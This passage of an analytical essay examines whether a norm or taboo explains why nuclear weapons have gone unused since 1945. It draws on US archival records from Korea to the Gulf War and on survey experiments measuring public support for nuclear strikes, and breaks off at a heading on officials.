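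Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to end the stalemate in Korea and was much readier to consider the bomb. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he suggested on 11 February that the area around Kaesong would make a good target for atomic weapons. Both sides had agreed to spare the area during armistice talks, and the American commander reported that it was now full of troops. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down this "false distinction".

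The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that seven weeks later Eisenhower conceded there were few good targets, but thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and a front line across the narrow waist of Korea. He worried about the effect on allies, who expected an atomic war between the superpowers to be fought on their territory. Still, he and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around the weapons.

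Some of the strongest sceptics of using atomic weapons in Korea were generals. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, from a meeting at about the same time, the army's chief of staff, J. Lawton Collins, pointed out that the enemy had dug in along 150 miles of front and that recent tests had shown well-protected men could survive close to an explosion. He added that American forces depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon, which would be ideal targets for a Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze of the State Department said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using atomic weapons. He warned that the bombs might not work well, which would make the rest of the stockpile seem less valuable, that the allies might object, and that the Soviet Union might retaliate in kind.

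In May 1953, Eisenhower suggested that using atomic bombs in Korea might be cheaper than shipping conventional ammunition to the front. The generals replied that the bombs would be most useful outside the country. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, warned that attacks beyond Korea might make NATO fall apart for a time, though he thought a quick victory would bring many friends back. A week later the council adopted a plan to expand the war with atomic weapons as a "general guide" in case the armistice talks collapsed. The attack would not have begun until about May 1954. China accepted terms within weeks, and the two sides signed an armistice in July.

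Tannenwald thinks the minutes show Eisenhower and Dulles worrying far more about the taboo than about Soviet retaliation. This fits the February and March meetings better than the one that adopted the plan. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was a Soviet air attack on Japan's almost undefended cities, and he ended the discussion by saying his only real worry was Soviet intervention. The allies' objections also came partly from fear of retaliation against them. When officials later discussed what to do if the war resumed, Dulles was more worried about a wider war than about the taboo. He opposed the generals' plan because it would probably lead to war with China and the Soviet Union, but minutes published by the Office of the Historian show that his department listed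 a full atomic strike inside Korea among the less dangerous alternatives.

### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

In the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led army fighting for Vietnam's independence, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. American army planners concluded that atomic weapons could relieve the garrison. Other branches criticised the idea on military and political grounds, and General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, had the study shelved, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*. Ridgway opposed any American air support. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked whether they should recommend offering it, he answered with an "emphatic and immediate 'No'", as he wrote in *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army*.

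At the end of April 1954, the National Security Council's planning staff discussed dropping one "new weapon", meaning an atomic bomb, on Viet Minh reserves behind the battlefield at Dien Bien Phu, and whether the United States could lend one to France. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, put these ideas to the president and Vice President Richard Nixon. According to Cutler's *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*, Eisenhower and Nixon thought the bomb very unlikely to work in the jungle and expected conventional bombs and napalm to do better. But they were willing to consider giving the French a few atomic bombs. Cutler recorded no moral objection from either man. The French garrison fell on 7 May.

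French officials' accounts are more definite. In an article by the historian Julian Jackson, relayed by the French news site Mediapart, a diplomat recalls Dulles asking the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, whether he would like two atomic bombs. According to the *Pentagon Papers Part V B 3c*, from the US Defense Department's secret history of the war, French officials believed that Dulles had made the offer, and Bidault was upset by it and thought the bombs would have done no good tactically. Whether Dulles meant to make an offer remains uncertain. If Bidault did turn one down, his reasons were at least partly military.

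The next crisis was over Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast held by the nationalist government on Taiwan. Communist China was shelling it, and Washington feared an invasion. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The United States also conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan.

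Schelling thought Quemoy was an unusually good opportunity to get rid of the nuclear taboo. An invasion fleet at sea, or troops on an empty beach, would have been a military target with no civilians nearby, and the attack would have been defensive. He doubted that Eisenhower had decided to take the opportunity. China never invaded, so Quemoy does not show that the United States held back.

### Vietnam

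The United States lost a long war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. Small nuclear bombs could have destroyed many targets there, including ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that nuclear attacks might have killed fewer people than the war did. He said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in the decision not to use them.

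Officials feared that invading North Vietnam or attacking it with nuclear weapons might bring in China, and that defeating China might require nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought the risk of a wider war was much lower than civilian officials did. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote to President Johnson in 1965 that a nuclear attack on China would probably pull in the Soviet Union, and that it would expose the United States to the charge of using nuclear weapons only against non-white people.

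Some of Johnson's advisers also thought that nuclear use was wrong. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. Rusk, by then secretary of state, said he would have considered using them only if the Soviet Union launched a massive attack on Western Europe. Official policy was to threaten first use, so neither man had an obvious reason to invent these views to influence an enemy. But both spoke years later, when such views made them look good. A memo written during the war is better evidence. In September 1967 an official listed seven ways to speed up progress and marked the last, devastating part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, as "virtually unthinkable".

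In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In each, a nuclear explosion would merely propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. The planners unanimously opposed them, even a version in which the nuclear explosion would happen in the United States. Cohen's examples came close to an experiment that removes the harm to civilians and keeps the nuclear explosion. But we can't tell from the planners' response whether they were moved by moral conviction or fear of precedent, because someone who wanted to preserve a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons would also have said no.

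In early 1968 North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut the group down for fear of leaks. Rumours spread anyway, and the public outcry infuriated President Johnson. The marines held out without nuclear weapons.

Nixon, who became president in 1969, had fewer scruples. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that included the possible use of nuclear weapons to block the main passes on the enemy's supply route. A separate, more secret study covered nuclear attacks on the railways to China. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge anti-war protests in October 1969. In 1985 he said he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, once to end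 the Vietnam War, but Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered them in a concrete crisis.

Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that Nixon would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept it secret, as he tried to do with the bombing of Cambodia. Her guess is about as good a way as any to distinguish his motives from Johnson's. Many of Johnson's officials seem to have thought that using nuclear weapons was wrong. Nixon didn't share that norm, but his fear of how people who did would react was enough to stop him.

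### Israel, Afghanistan and the Falklands

Less is known about the wars that other nuclear-armed states fought. Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, had probably built a few by October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Schelling suggested that Israel must have been tempted to use them on the Egyptian troops who had crossed the Suez Canal, since they were massed in a desert with few civilians. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, later told the historian Avner Cohen that on the second day of the war the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused.

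One man's memory decades later is weak evidence, and it doesn't settle why Meir objected. She may have objected on principle, but she also risked losing American aid, and the Soviet Union backed Egypt. Israel's army soon recovered, so she never had to choose between using nuclear weapons and being defeated.

Schelling considered the Soviet war in Afghanistan (1979–1989) a dramatic sign that the Soviet Union had absorbed the norm. He had seen no public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there, and he thought the idea would not have occurred to anyone. But Soviet leaders didn't discuss such things in public, and nuclear weapons would have been of little use against an enemy made up mostly of scattered guerrillas. The lack of public discussion is therefore as consistent with ordinary military judgment as with a taboo.

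Britain's 1982 war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands is even weaker evidence of a taboo. Some British ships carried nuclear depth charges when they sailed, as the Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2003. Tannenwald lists the war as one where fear of retaliation cannot explain non-use. She is right, but a taboo is hardly needed to explain it either, because Britain was trying to recover islands where its own citizens lived and did so in ten weeks with conventional forces.

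Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982 even though Britain could have destroyed its cities with nuclear weapons. China in 1950, Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 1991 also fought nuclear-armed states. Tannenwald suggests that a widespread norm made such governments more confident that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. But they could also have been confident because they thought the stakes were too small or the weapons too clumsy, so these cases are at most suggestive evidence of a norm.

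### The Gulf War, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The United States had good military reasons to consider using nuclear weapons. Iraq had chemical weapons, underground bunkers and a huge army in open desert, and it had no nuclear weapons of its own. American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons.

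According to later memoirs, President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not respond with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His officials kept the threat vague in public, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". They hoped that weapons they had privately ruled out would still provide some deterrence. Schelling thought that if a devastating chemical attack had made Bush want to escalate, the military would have chosen nuclear weapons. Bush's decision suggests otherwise, though nobody knows whether he would have stuck to it after thousands of American deaths.

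By now, officials talked about the norm as their own. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that they were not going to "let that genie loose". Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of small nuclear weapons, "we just don't do things like that." Tannenwald treats this as evidence that non-use had become part of how Americans saw themselves. An army planner gave the more calculating reason that using the weapons would lose the coalition the moral high ground.

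But the coalition was sure it could win without nuclear weapons, so respecting the norm required little sacrifice. Powell's memoirs also give a practical reason for not using them. He had a small team work out how many nuclear weapons it would take to attack Iraqi divisions, and a single division in the desert would have required a considerable number. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because earlier governments had regarded nuclear weapons as unusable and paid for other weapons. She also thinks the taboo made other destruction easier to accept. The bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems led indirectly to many civilian deaths but attracted much less condemnation than even a small nuclear weapon would have.

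### Convention, taboo or tradition

Schelling's explanation depends on the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. By the end of the 1950s engineers could build nuclear weapons smaller than the largest conventional bombs, so size no longer separated the two. People still treated even the smallest nuclear weapon as a different kind of thing, and Schelling thought this perception was most of the difference. If armies could use small nuclear weapons, there would be no obvious place to stop. He compared refusing to use even small ones to a recovering alcoholic refusing one little drink.

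People thought the line against nuclear use was worth defending even when the proposed use looked harmless. In the 1970s some engineers proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously, without bothering to argue. Countries have observed similar limits in war. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb air bases in China. Chinese pilots flying from those bases touched their wheels down in North Korea on the way to their targets, so that the raids would officially start inside the war zone.

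Dulles wanted to erase the line between nuclear and conventional weapons because he understood how such a line works. In October 1953 the US government declared that it would treat nuclear weapons as being "as available for use as other munitions". Schelling called this more rhetorical than factual, since a government can't abolish a taboo by declaring it gone. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed their nuclear policy.

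Johnson took the opposite view in September 1964. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," he said, and to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". He had an electoral motive for saying so, since he was running against Barry Goldwater, who had called small nuclear weapons conventional. Schelling was impressed that Johnson spoke of the 19 years as an investment. That investment grew with each year of non-use, and a government that used a nuclear weapon would destroy it.

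Schelling also found evidence in military budgets. From 1962 the Kennedy administration urged NATO to build up expensive conventional forces so that a war in Europe would not have to become nuclear. Soviet officials publicly denied that such a war could stay conventional, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling called this spending on both sides unspoken arms control, as real as a signed treaty. It shows that both sides wanted to avoid nuclear war, but fear alone would explain that, so it is poor evidence that either thought nuclear use was wrong.

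Tannenwald's taboo is stronger than Schelling's convention. She looks for officials who said that nuclear use was wrong, or who complained that other people thought so. By her account, the taboo was weak during the Korean War and worked mainly by making nuclear use politically damaging. By the Vietnam War many senior officials shared it, and by 1991 officials took it for granted. Over the same period, the burden of proof moved from people who opposed using the weapons to people who wanted even to discuss using them.

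In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, argues that "taboo" is the wrong word because a true taboo would stop governments from planning and threatening first use, and several do both. He explains non-use by a tradition that rests largely on reputation, because leaders do not want to disgrace themselves or encourage others by breaking it. Goddard and Larkin place Scott Sagan in the same camp and describe this tradition as a pragmatic habit. Paul's explanation fits Nixon better than Tannenwald's does, but it fits McNamara worse.

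The main explanations fit different cases.

| Explanation | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Berlin 1961, Cuba 1962, partly Korea | Vietnam, the Gulf |
| Little military use or few targets | Dien Bien Phu, Afghanistan, the Falklands | North Vietnam's ports and railways |
| Objections from allies and the public | Korea, Vietnam under Nixon | McNamara's private advice |
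| Fear of setting a precedent | The Gulf | Korea, where hardly anyone mentioned it |
| Belief that nuclear use is wrong | Truman, McNamara, Rusk | Eisenhower, Nixon |

Fear of setting a precedent by using nuclear weapons came late. Schelling could not recall it as an important consideration in the Korean War, and Tannenwald found little sign of it in the records before the early 1960s, when officials began to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. This makes sense, since nuclear weapons had gone unused for only five years when the Korean War began, so there was little precedent to break.

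### Crises between the superpowers

Deterrence explains non-use better than a norm does when both sides had nuclear weapons, and Schelling and Tannenwald both accept this. Schelling said that the prospect of retaliation made starting a nuclear war look unwise to both superpowers except in the worst imaginable emergency, which never arose. Tannenwald finds deterrence compelling for the period after the late 1950s, when the United States became vulnerable to Soviet attack.

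The wars against non-nuclear states therefore do not show that the norm held the superpowers back from each other. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave Kennedy a plan with four stages of escalation, the last of which, Goddard and Larkin note, was general nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles. His brother Robert objected that a surprise air strike would be like Pearl Harbor, but he was objecting to surprise attacks rather than to nuclear weapons. The United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union, yet both leaders backed away from war, as we would expect if they considered losing even a few cities unacceptable.

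Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute in Washington, disagreed. He thought deterrence had failed often enough that it deserved only some of the credit for non-use, and gave more to the image of the mushroom cloud, wise decisions and luck. The image could support either explanation, because a leader might hold back out of fear of a mushroom cloud over his own capital or out of moral objection to causing one elsewhere.

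### Individuals

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, and the air inside was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who was also on board, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans have disputed Orlov's story, and historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing.

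If Orlov was right, deterrence and the norm were both failing, because a captain who believes war has begun may think he has nothing left to lose and would be answering an attack. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to avoid war, but neither knew what was happening on B-59. Arkhipov was aboard by chance, since he could have been on any of the four submarines in the group.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched first one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction before he could be certain. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

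Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for other evidence. But if they had believed the warning, the norm would not have restrained them, because Tannenwald's taboo covers only first use and they would have seen a Soviet launch as retaliation. Deterrence would have made a launch more likely by giving them a reason to fire before the missiles landed. Petrov used an idea from deterrence theory, that a real first strike would be enormous, to conclude that there was no attack.

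### What archives can and cannot show

Archives can show which options officials discussed and which reasons they thought would persuade their colleagues. The minutes of 1953, for example, show that officials did not unthinkingly accept the nuclear taboo from the start. The minutes also suggest that Eisenhower was not just bluffing about using nuclear weapons, since he was talking to his own advisers and not to Moscow.

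But minutes are summaries, and an official wrote up the meeting of 31 March 1953 a week later. The published version cuts off partway through Dulles's remark that the government should try to change public feeling about the bomb. The missing words, secret until 1996, were a complaint about spending "such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use". In this case the secrecy hid evidence that Dulles felt constrained.

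Witnesses' accounts also differ. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that, when Cutler raised atomic weapons for Indochina, Eisenhower said the United States could not use them unilaterally. Cutler's memo on the conversation does not include this remark. Nixon may have embellished the story, or Cutler may have left the remark out. Some papers no longer exist, such as Powell's study of nuclear attacks on Iraqi troops, which he had destroyed after showing it to the defence secretary.

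Even a perfect transcript would not settle officials' motives, because they choose the arguments they expect to work. Tannenwald counts officials' mentions of the taboo as evidence for it, whether they share it or merely resent it. She adds that a taboo may become so strong that nobody mentions it. Both claims are reasonable, but together they make her theory hard to refute, because both mentions and silence can count in its favour. Silence is better evidence of a taboo where nuclear weapons would clearly have been useful, as in Vietnam.

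Most of this evidence is American. Tannenwald admits that a democracy with a vocal public may be an easy case for her theory, and that leaders elsewhere may respect the taboo only to avoid offending others. Historians know far less about what Soviet, Chinese, Israeli, Indian and Pakistani leaders said in private. They also have no record of a government that was about to be destroyed, had a nuclear weapon that could save it, and faced no threat of retaliation for using it.

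## How firmly do citizens and officials hold the norm today?

Historians can't rerun the Vietnam War with better targets or braver allies to see whether decisions about nuclear weapons would have changed. Survey experiments are the nearest substitute. Researchers write versions of a news story about an imaginary war that differ in one detail, then assign them to readers at random. If readers of one version support a nuclear strike much more often than readers of another, the changed detail is almost certainly the reason.

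### Strikes that offer an advantage

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in 2013 that became a model for later ones. American respondents read a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles. Either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. When the chances were equal, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to 39% when the conventional strike had a 70% chance, and to 51% when it had a 45% chance.

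So most people avoid nuclear weapons when doing so has no downside. But if they held a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, support should have stayed low as the nuclear strike became more useful. Allison, Herzog and Sukin note in *Too brutal for war* (2026) that opponents worried mainly that a strike would set a precedent and lead to nuclear attacks on the United States.

In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a choice like the one Truman faced in 1945, but set in a war with Iran. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, their mock article described an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier that killed 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and Iran refuses to surrender. The president can continue the ground war and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian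 city and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb, as did about 48% of another group told that it would kill 2 million civilians. A majority said they would approve if the president used it.

Sagan and Valentino then joined Janina Dill to ask whether Americans were unusual. They gave people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel a scenario in which terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital. According to *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025), a conventional strike had a 45% chance of stopping the attack and a nuclear strike 90%. Either strike would kill 2,700 people, and the chemical attack would kill 3,000. French respondents were as willing as Americans to choose the nuclear strike, Israelis were at least as willing, and the British were more reluctant.

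In that story, the nuclear strike saves 2,700 people on average and kills 2,700, while the conventional strike saves 1,350 and kills 2,700. Anyone who counted all lives equally would have no reason to launch either. People who chose the nuclear strike were mostly putting their compatriots first, and that preference shows up in most of these experiments more than any liking for nuclear weapons does.

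### Are the scenarios fair?

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery argued in 2020 that the Iran story was an unrealistically hard test of the norm because it offered only a nuclear strike or a bloody ground war, while a real president could also negotiate, wait or withdraw. When they reran the scenario with wording that prompted respondents to consider law and ethics, support for bombing civilians fell. Schwartz (2024) lists other studies in which support dropped after respondents read vivid descriptions of civilian suffering, heard leaders speak against nuclear use, or learned about environmental damage. None of these studies found anything close to an absolute prohibition.

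He also defends the hard scenarios, arguing that upholding the norm is easy when nuclear weapons offer no advantage, so only a scenario in which they do can measure the norm's strength. This is right, and the same standard made Vietnam better evidence than the Falklands. But a hard scenario tests the norm only if it is hard because the strike would be useful, not because the researcher has removed the other options.

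Carpenter and Montgomery's result also has a weakness, because their respondents considered law and ethics without hearing a president argue the opposite case. Sagan and Valentino (2025) therefore tested messages designed to reduce support for nuclear use in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes the study's novelty as putting hawkish and dovish arguments in direct competition, as in a real debate. This is closer to what Goddard and Larkin mean by norm contestation, which they think most surveys miss.

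### How many soldiers, and which bombs

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in June 2026, is the most thorough rerun of the Iran story. It reports on 2,957 Americans, surveyed in the autumn of 2024, who each read one of fourteen versions. In most versions, the nuclear strike ended the war and saved every soldier who would otherwise have died. When the article did not mention American deaths, about 14% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Support rose with the number of soldiers at risk and reached 50% at 40,000. Support for a strike killing 2 million civilians rose from about 15% to 36%.

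These figures show that people differ in how strongly they object to nuclear use. An absolute taboo would hold however many soldiers a strike saved, and about half of the respondents may have one, since they refused even to save 40,000. Others accepted a strike to save fewer. More than a fifth accepted one to save only 100 soldiers, which suggests that they had little moral objection to it. One respondent explained that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok" but that 2 million was too many. This person applied a rule about proportion and had no particular objection to nuclear weapons.

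The researchers then offered everyone the same three options: the ground war, the bomb that would kill 100,000 people and the bomb that would kill 2 million. Among people who had first considered only the larger bomb, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%. Among those who had first considered the smaller bomb, it barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%. In all, 169 people who had chosen the ground war now chose the smaller bomb, and one called it "kind of like a bargain".

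Both groups ended up with the same choice, but support differed by about eight points because of what they had seen first. A president would also receive a list of options chosen by officials, probably in a hurry. An adviser who presented a massive strike first might make a low-yield one look moderate. This adds a psychological reason to worry about the precise weapons discussed earlier, because their defenders recommend them mainly by comparison with bigger ones.

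Republicans backed the smaller bomb about twice as often as Democrats, 43.5% against 20.6%. Respondents also answered eight questions about punishment and related views, such as whether they favoured the death penalty or believed in Hell. But among those with the most punitive answers, the parties did not differ, and 47% of each preferred the bomb. Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons in every version of the story that gave a number of soldiers at risk, and less willing when it gave none.

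### Holding the damage constant

Allison and colleagues designed an experiment to separate dislike of nuclear weapons from dislike of their effects. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might bomb a munitions factory in China or Russia. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike from 1 to 5 and chose one from each pair. The strikes varied randomly in weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear), chance of success (65% or 95%), target country, and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

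Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval by 0.18 points. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57. Replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered it by 0.91, the most of any weapon. Biological and chemical weapons lowered it almost as much, while approval was much higher for cluster munitions. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a lower one, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike.

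Allison and colleagues estimate that changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear reduced approval of a strike more than any increase in deaths did. This is the best survey evidence that Americans object to nuclear weapons as such. The paper nevertheless treats the number of deaths as the main influence, and more respondents said that deaths mattered very much to them (71%) than said the same of the weapon (58%).

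The penalty for using a nuclear weapon was largest, at 1.11 points, when the strike would kill only "some" people, and it fell to 0.70 when it would kill "a massive amount". People who hold a taboo might well answer like this, since they object to a small nuclear strike that others would tolerate. But the experiment may have kept only the wording constant, not the number of deaths people imagined. Respondents may not have believed that a nuclear bomb would kill only "some" people, or may have pictured a far larger "massive amount" when the weapon was nuclear.

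The other doubt concerns retaliation. Respondents thought a significant counterattack about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1%) and a chemical one (87.6%), and more likely after a biological strike than a nuclear one. Allison and colleagues conclude that fear of retaliation doesn't explain why people dislike some weapons more than others. But they measured only how likely respondents thought a counterattack was (the probability of punishment, p, in Becker's model), not how severe they thought it would be (its size, f). Respondents might have thought China equally likely to retaliate after a conventional or a nuclear strike, but expected it to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear one.

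That may also help explain why support was so much lower than in the earlier studies, which used al-Qaeda and a non-nuclear Iran as the enemy. Respondents could also choose among several non-nuclear weapons, which probably lowered support for nuclear use further. The options offered had affected answers in the Iran experiment too, where adding a less terrible nuclear option raised support.

### What people say when asked directly

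Opposition to nuclear use looks much firmer in ordinary polls. In January 2025 the Italian sociologists Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Some 81% agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that their use is always wrong. Only 10% agreed that they are merely more powerful and may sometimes be appropriate, and 9% didn't answer. Younger people were more likely to accept their use.

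They then asked the 81% for a reason. Converting those answers into shares of the whole sample makes the result look rather different.

| Main reason for rejecting nuclear use | Share of those who call it always wrong | Approximate share of all Italians surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 51% | 41% |
| Possible retaliation | 15% | 12% |
| It is immoral | 12% | 10% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% | 6% |
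| It would set a precedent | 8% | 6% |
| It is illegal | 6% | 5% |

Only about one Italian in ten called nuclear use always wrong because it is immoral in itself. By far the most common reason was harm to civilians, which a precise enough weapon might largely avoid. Italians who agree on the norm do so for different reasons, and their consensus is more fragile than the 81% suggests. The question may also have inflated that figure, because it joined two claims and left no option for someone who thought nuclear weapons fundamentally different but acceptable as a last resort.

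Russia is a more important case, because its government has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023), Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco presented a representative sample of Russians with a scenario in which Moscow, at war with NATO in the Baltic states, considered a limited nuclear strike to avoid defeat. Respondents were significantly more averse to the nuclear strike than to a matching conventional one. After the invasion, Smetana and Onderco ran another experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance, to see whether war and nuclear threats had weakened that aversion. They found that opinion about using nuclear weapons against NATO was largely stable, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*.

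Russian opinion about using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none, has changed more. In June 2026 the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, found that 60% of Russians thought using nuclear weapons in the war could not be justified and 29% thought it could, according to Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026). The 29% was down from a peak of 39% in November 2024, when Ukraine first fired American long-range missiles into Russia and the Kremlin widened its stated conditions for nuclear use. Supporters of nuclear use were a minority even at the peak, but they were more than a third of the public, and for them the norm was not a taboo.

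Smetana and Onderco also asked Russians about a nuclear explosion over the Black Sea, meant only as a warning. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that 64% opposed it, compared with 71% who opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine. The warning explosion would cause almost no immediate deaths, yet opposition to it was only seven points lower. Either most of these Russians object to any nuclear explosion or they fear what would follow it. Fear is plausible, since 82% of respondents in a poll published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs called a nuclear exchange with the United States a critical threat, although three-quarters supported the war.

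Russians have reason to be careful with pollsters, because the state has jailed people for criticising the war. But caution would probably make them sound more willing to support the government's threats, so actual opposition may be at least as high as the polls show.

### Why the two methods disagree

Battistelli and Farruggia explain the gap by distinguishing opinions from attitudes. Direct questions elicit opinions, which are considered and fairly abstract, while scenarios elicit attitudes, which are practical and emotional. They think both are real and worth measuring. That is reasonable, but the distinction doesn't establish which would matter in a crisis.

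A simpler explanation is that the scenarios attach a large benefit to nuclear use and the polls don't. Someone can tell a pollster that nuclear use is always wrong without giving anything up, but in the Iran scenario the same answer means accepting the deaths of 20,000 Americans. People who would refuse a strike with no stated benefit but accept one with a large benefit will appear as opponents in a poll and supporters in a scenario, even though they may not have changed their minds. Lauren Sukin and two colleagues found something similar when they surveyed many countries: the same publics approved of both using nuclear weapons and banning them.

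Details of the scenarios also push people toward nuclear use. In the four-country study, respondents read a headline in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff said a nuclear strike would double the chances of success. Few people feel able to overrule generals on a military question. Battistelli and Farruggia criticise such cues, as well as the use of an imminent attack on the respondent's own capital to stir emotion. Dill, Sagan and Valentino replied that their respondents were, if anything, too calm, because no newspaper article can reproduce the fear and anger of 1945.

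Dishonesty is a less likely explanation. Schwartz cites research that found no sign of people hiding their views on nuclear weapons to look respectable, though some hid their views on chemical weapons. Other research found that respondents rarely adjust their answers to please researchers, even when told what the researchers expect.

Results from both polls and scenarios are consistent with a conditional norm. Most people have some moral objection to using nuclear weapons, but many would set it aside to save tens of thousands of their own soldiers. Polls measure how many people object, while scenarios measure how strong the objection is. Scenarios are the better guide to behaviour in a desperate war, because the norm would come under pressure only when nuclear use offered a large gain.

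### Would the public punish another country?

Without a central enforcer, the norm depends partly on people in other countries condemning whoever breaks it. Schwartz tested this in 2021 with three experiments in the United States and one in India. He reused the terrorist laboratory story but randomly varied which country attacked. In the first experiment, with about 800 Americans, 53.8% approved when the United States made the nuclear strike and 54.3% when France did. Approval was about 44% for Pakistan and about 40% for Russia.

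He had registered in advance a prediction that people would judge an ally more harshly than they would judge their own government. He found no significant difference, whether the ally or partner was France, Israel or, for Indian respondents, the United States. Americans judged Russia more harshly, but they also did so for an otherwise identical conventional strike, so their disapproval had more to do with Russia than with nuclear weapons. On this evidence, condemnation of an attacker would come mainly from countries that already disliked it.

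Schwartz's results show that the publics of allied countries may not punish a nuclear strike on principle. This is a problem for decentralised enforcement, because allies have the most support to withdraw. But neither of the targets in his study, a terrorist group and a non-nuclear Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and allies' objections during the Korean War came partly from fear of Soviet retaliation. Allied publics may still punish a strike if they fear retaliation, and their governments may react more strongly than the publics do.

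### Officials

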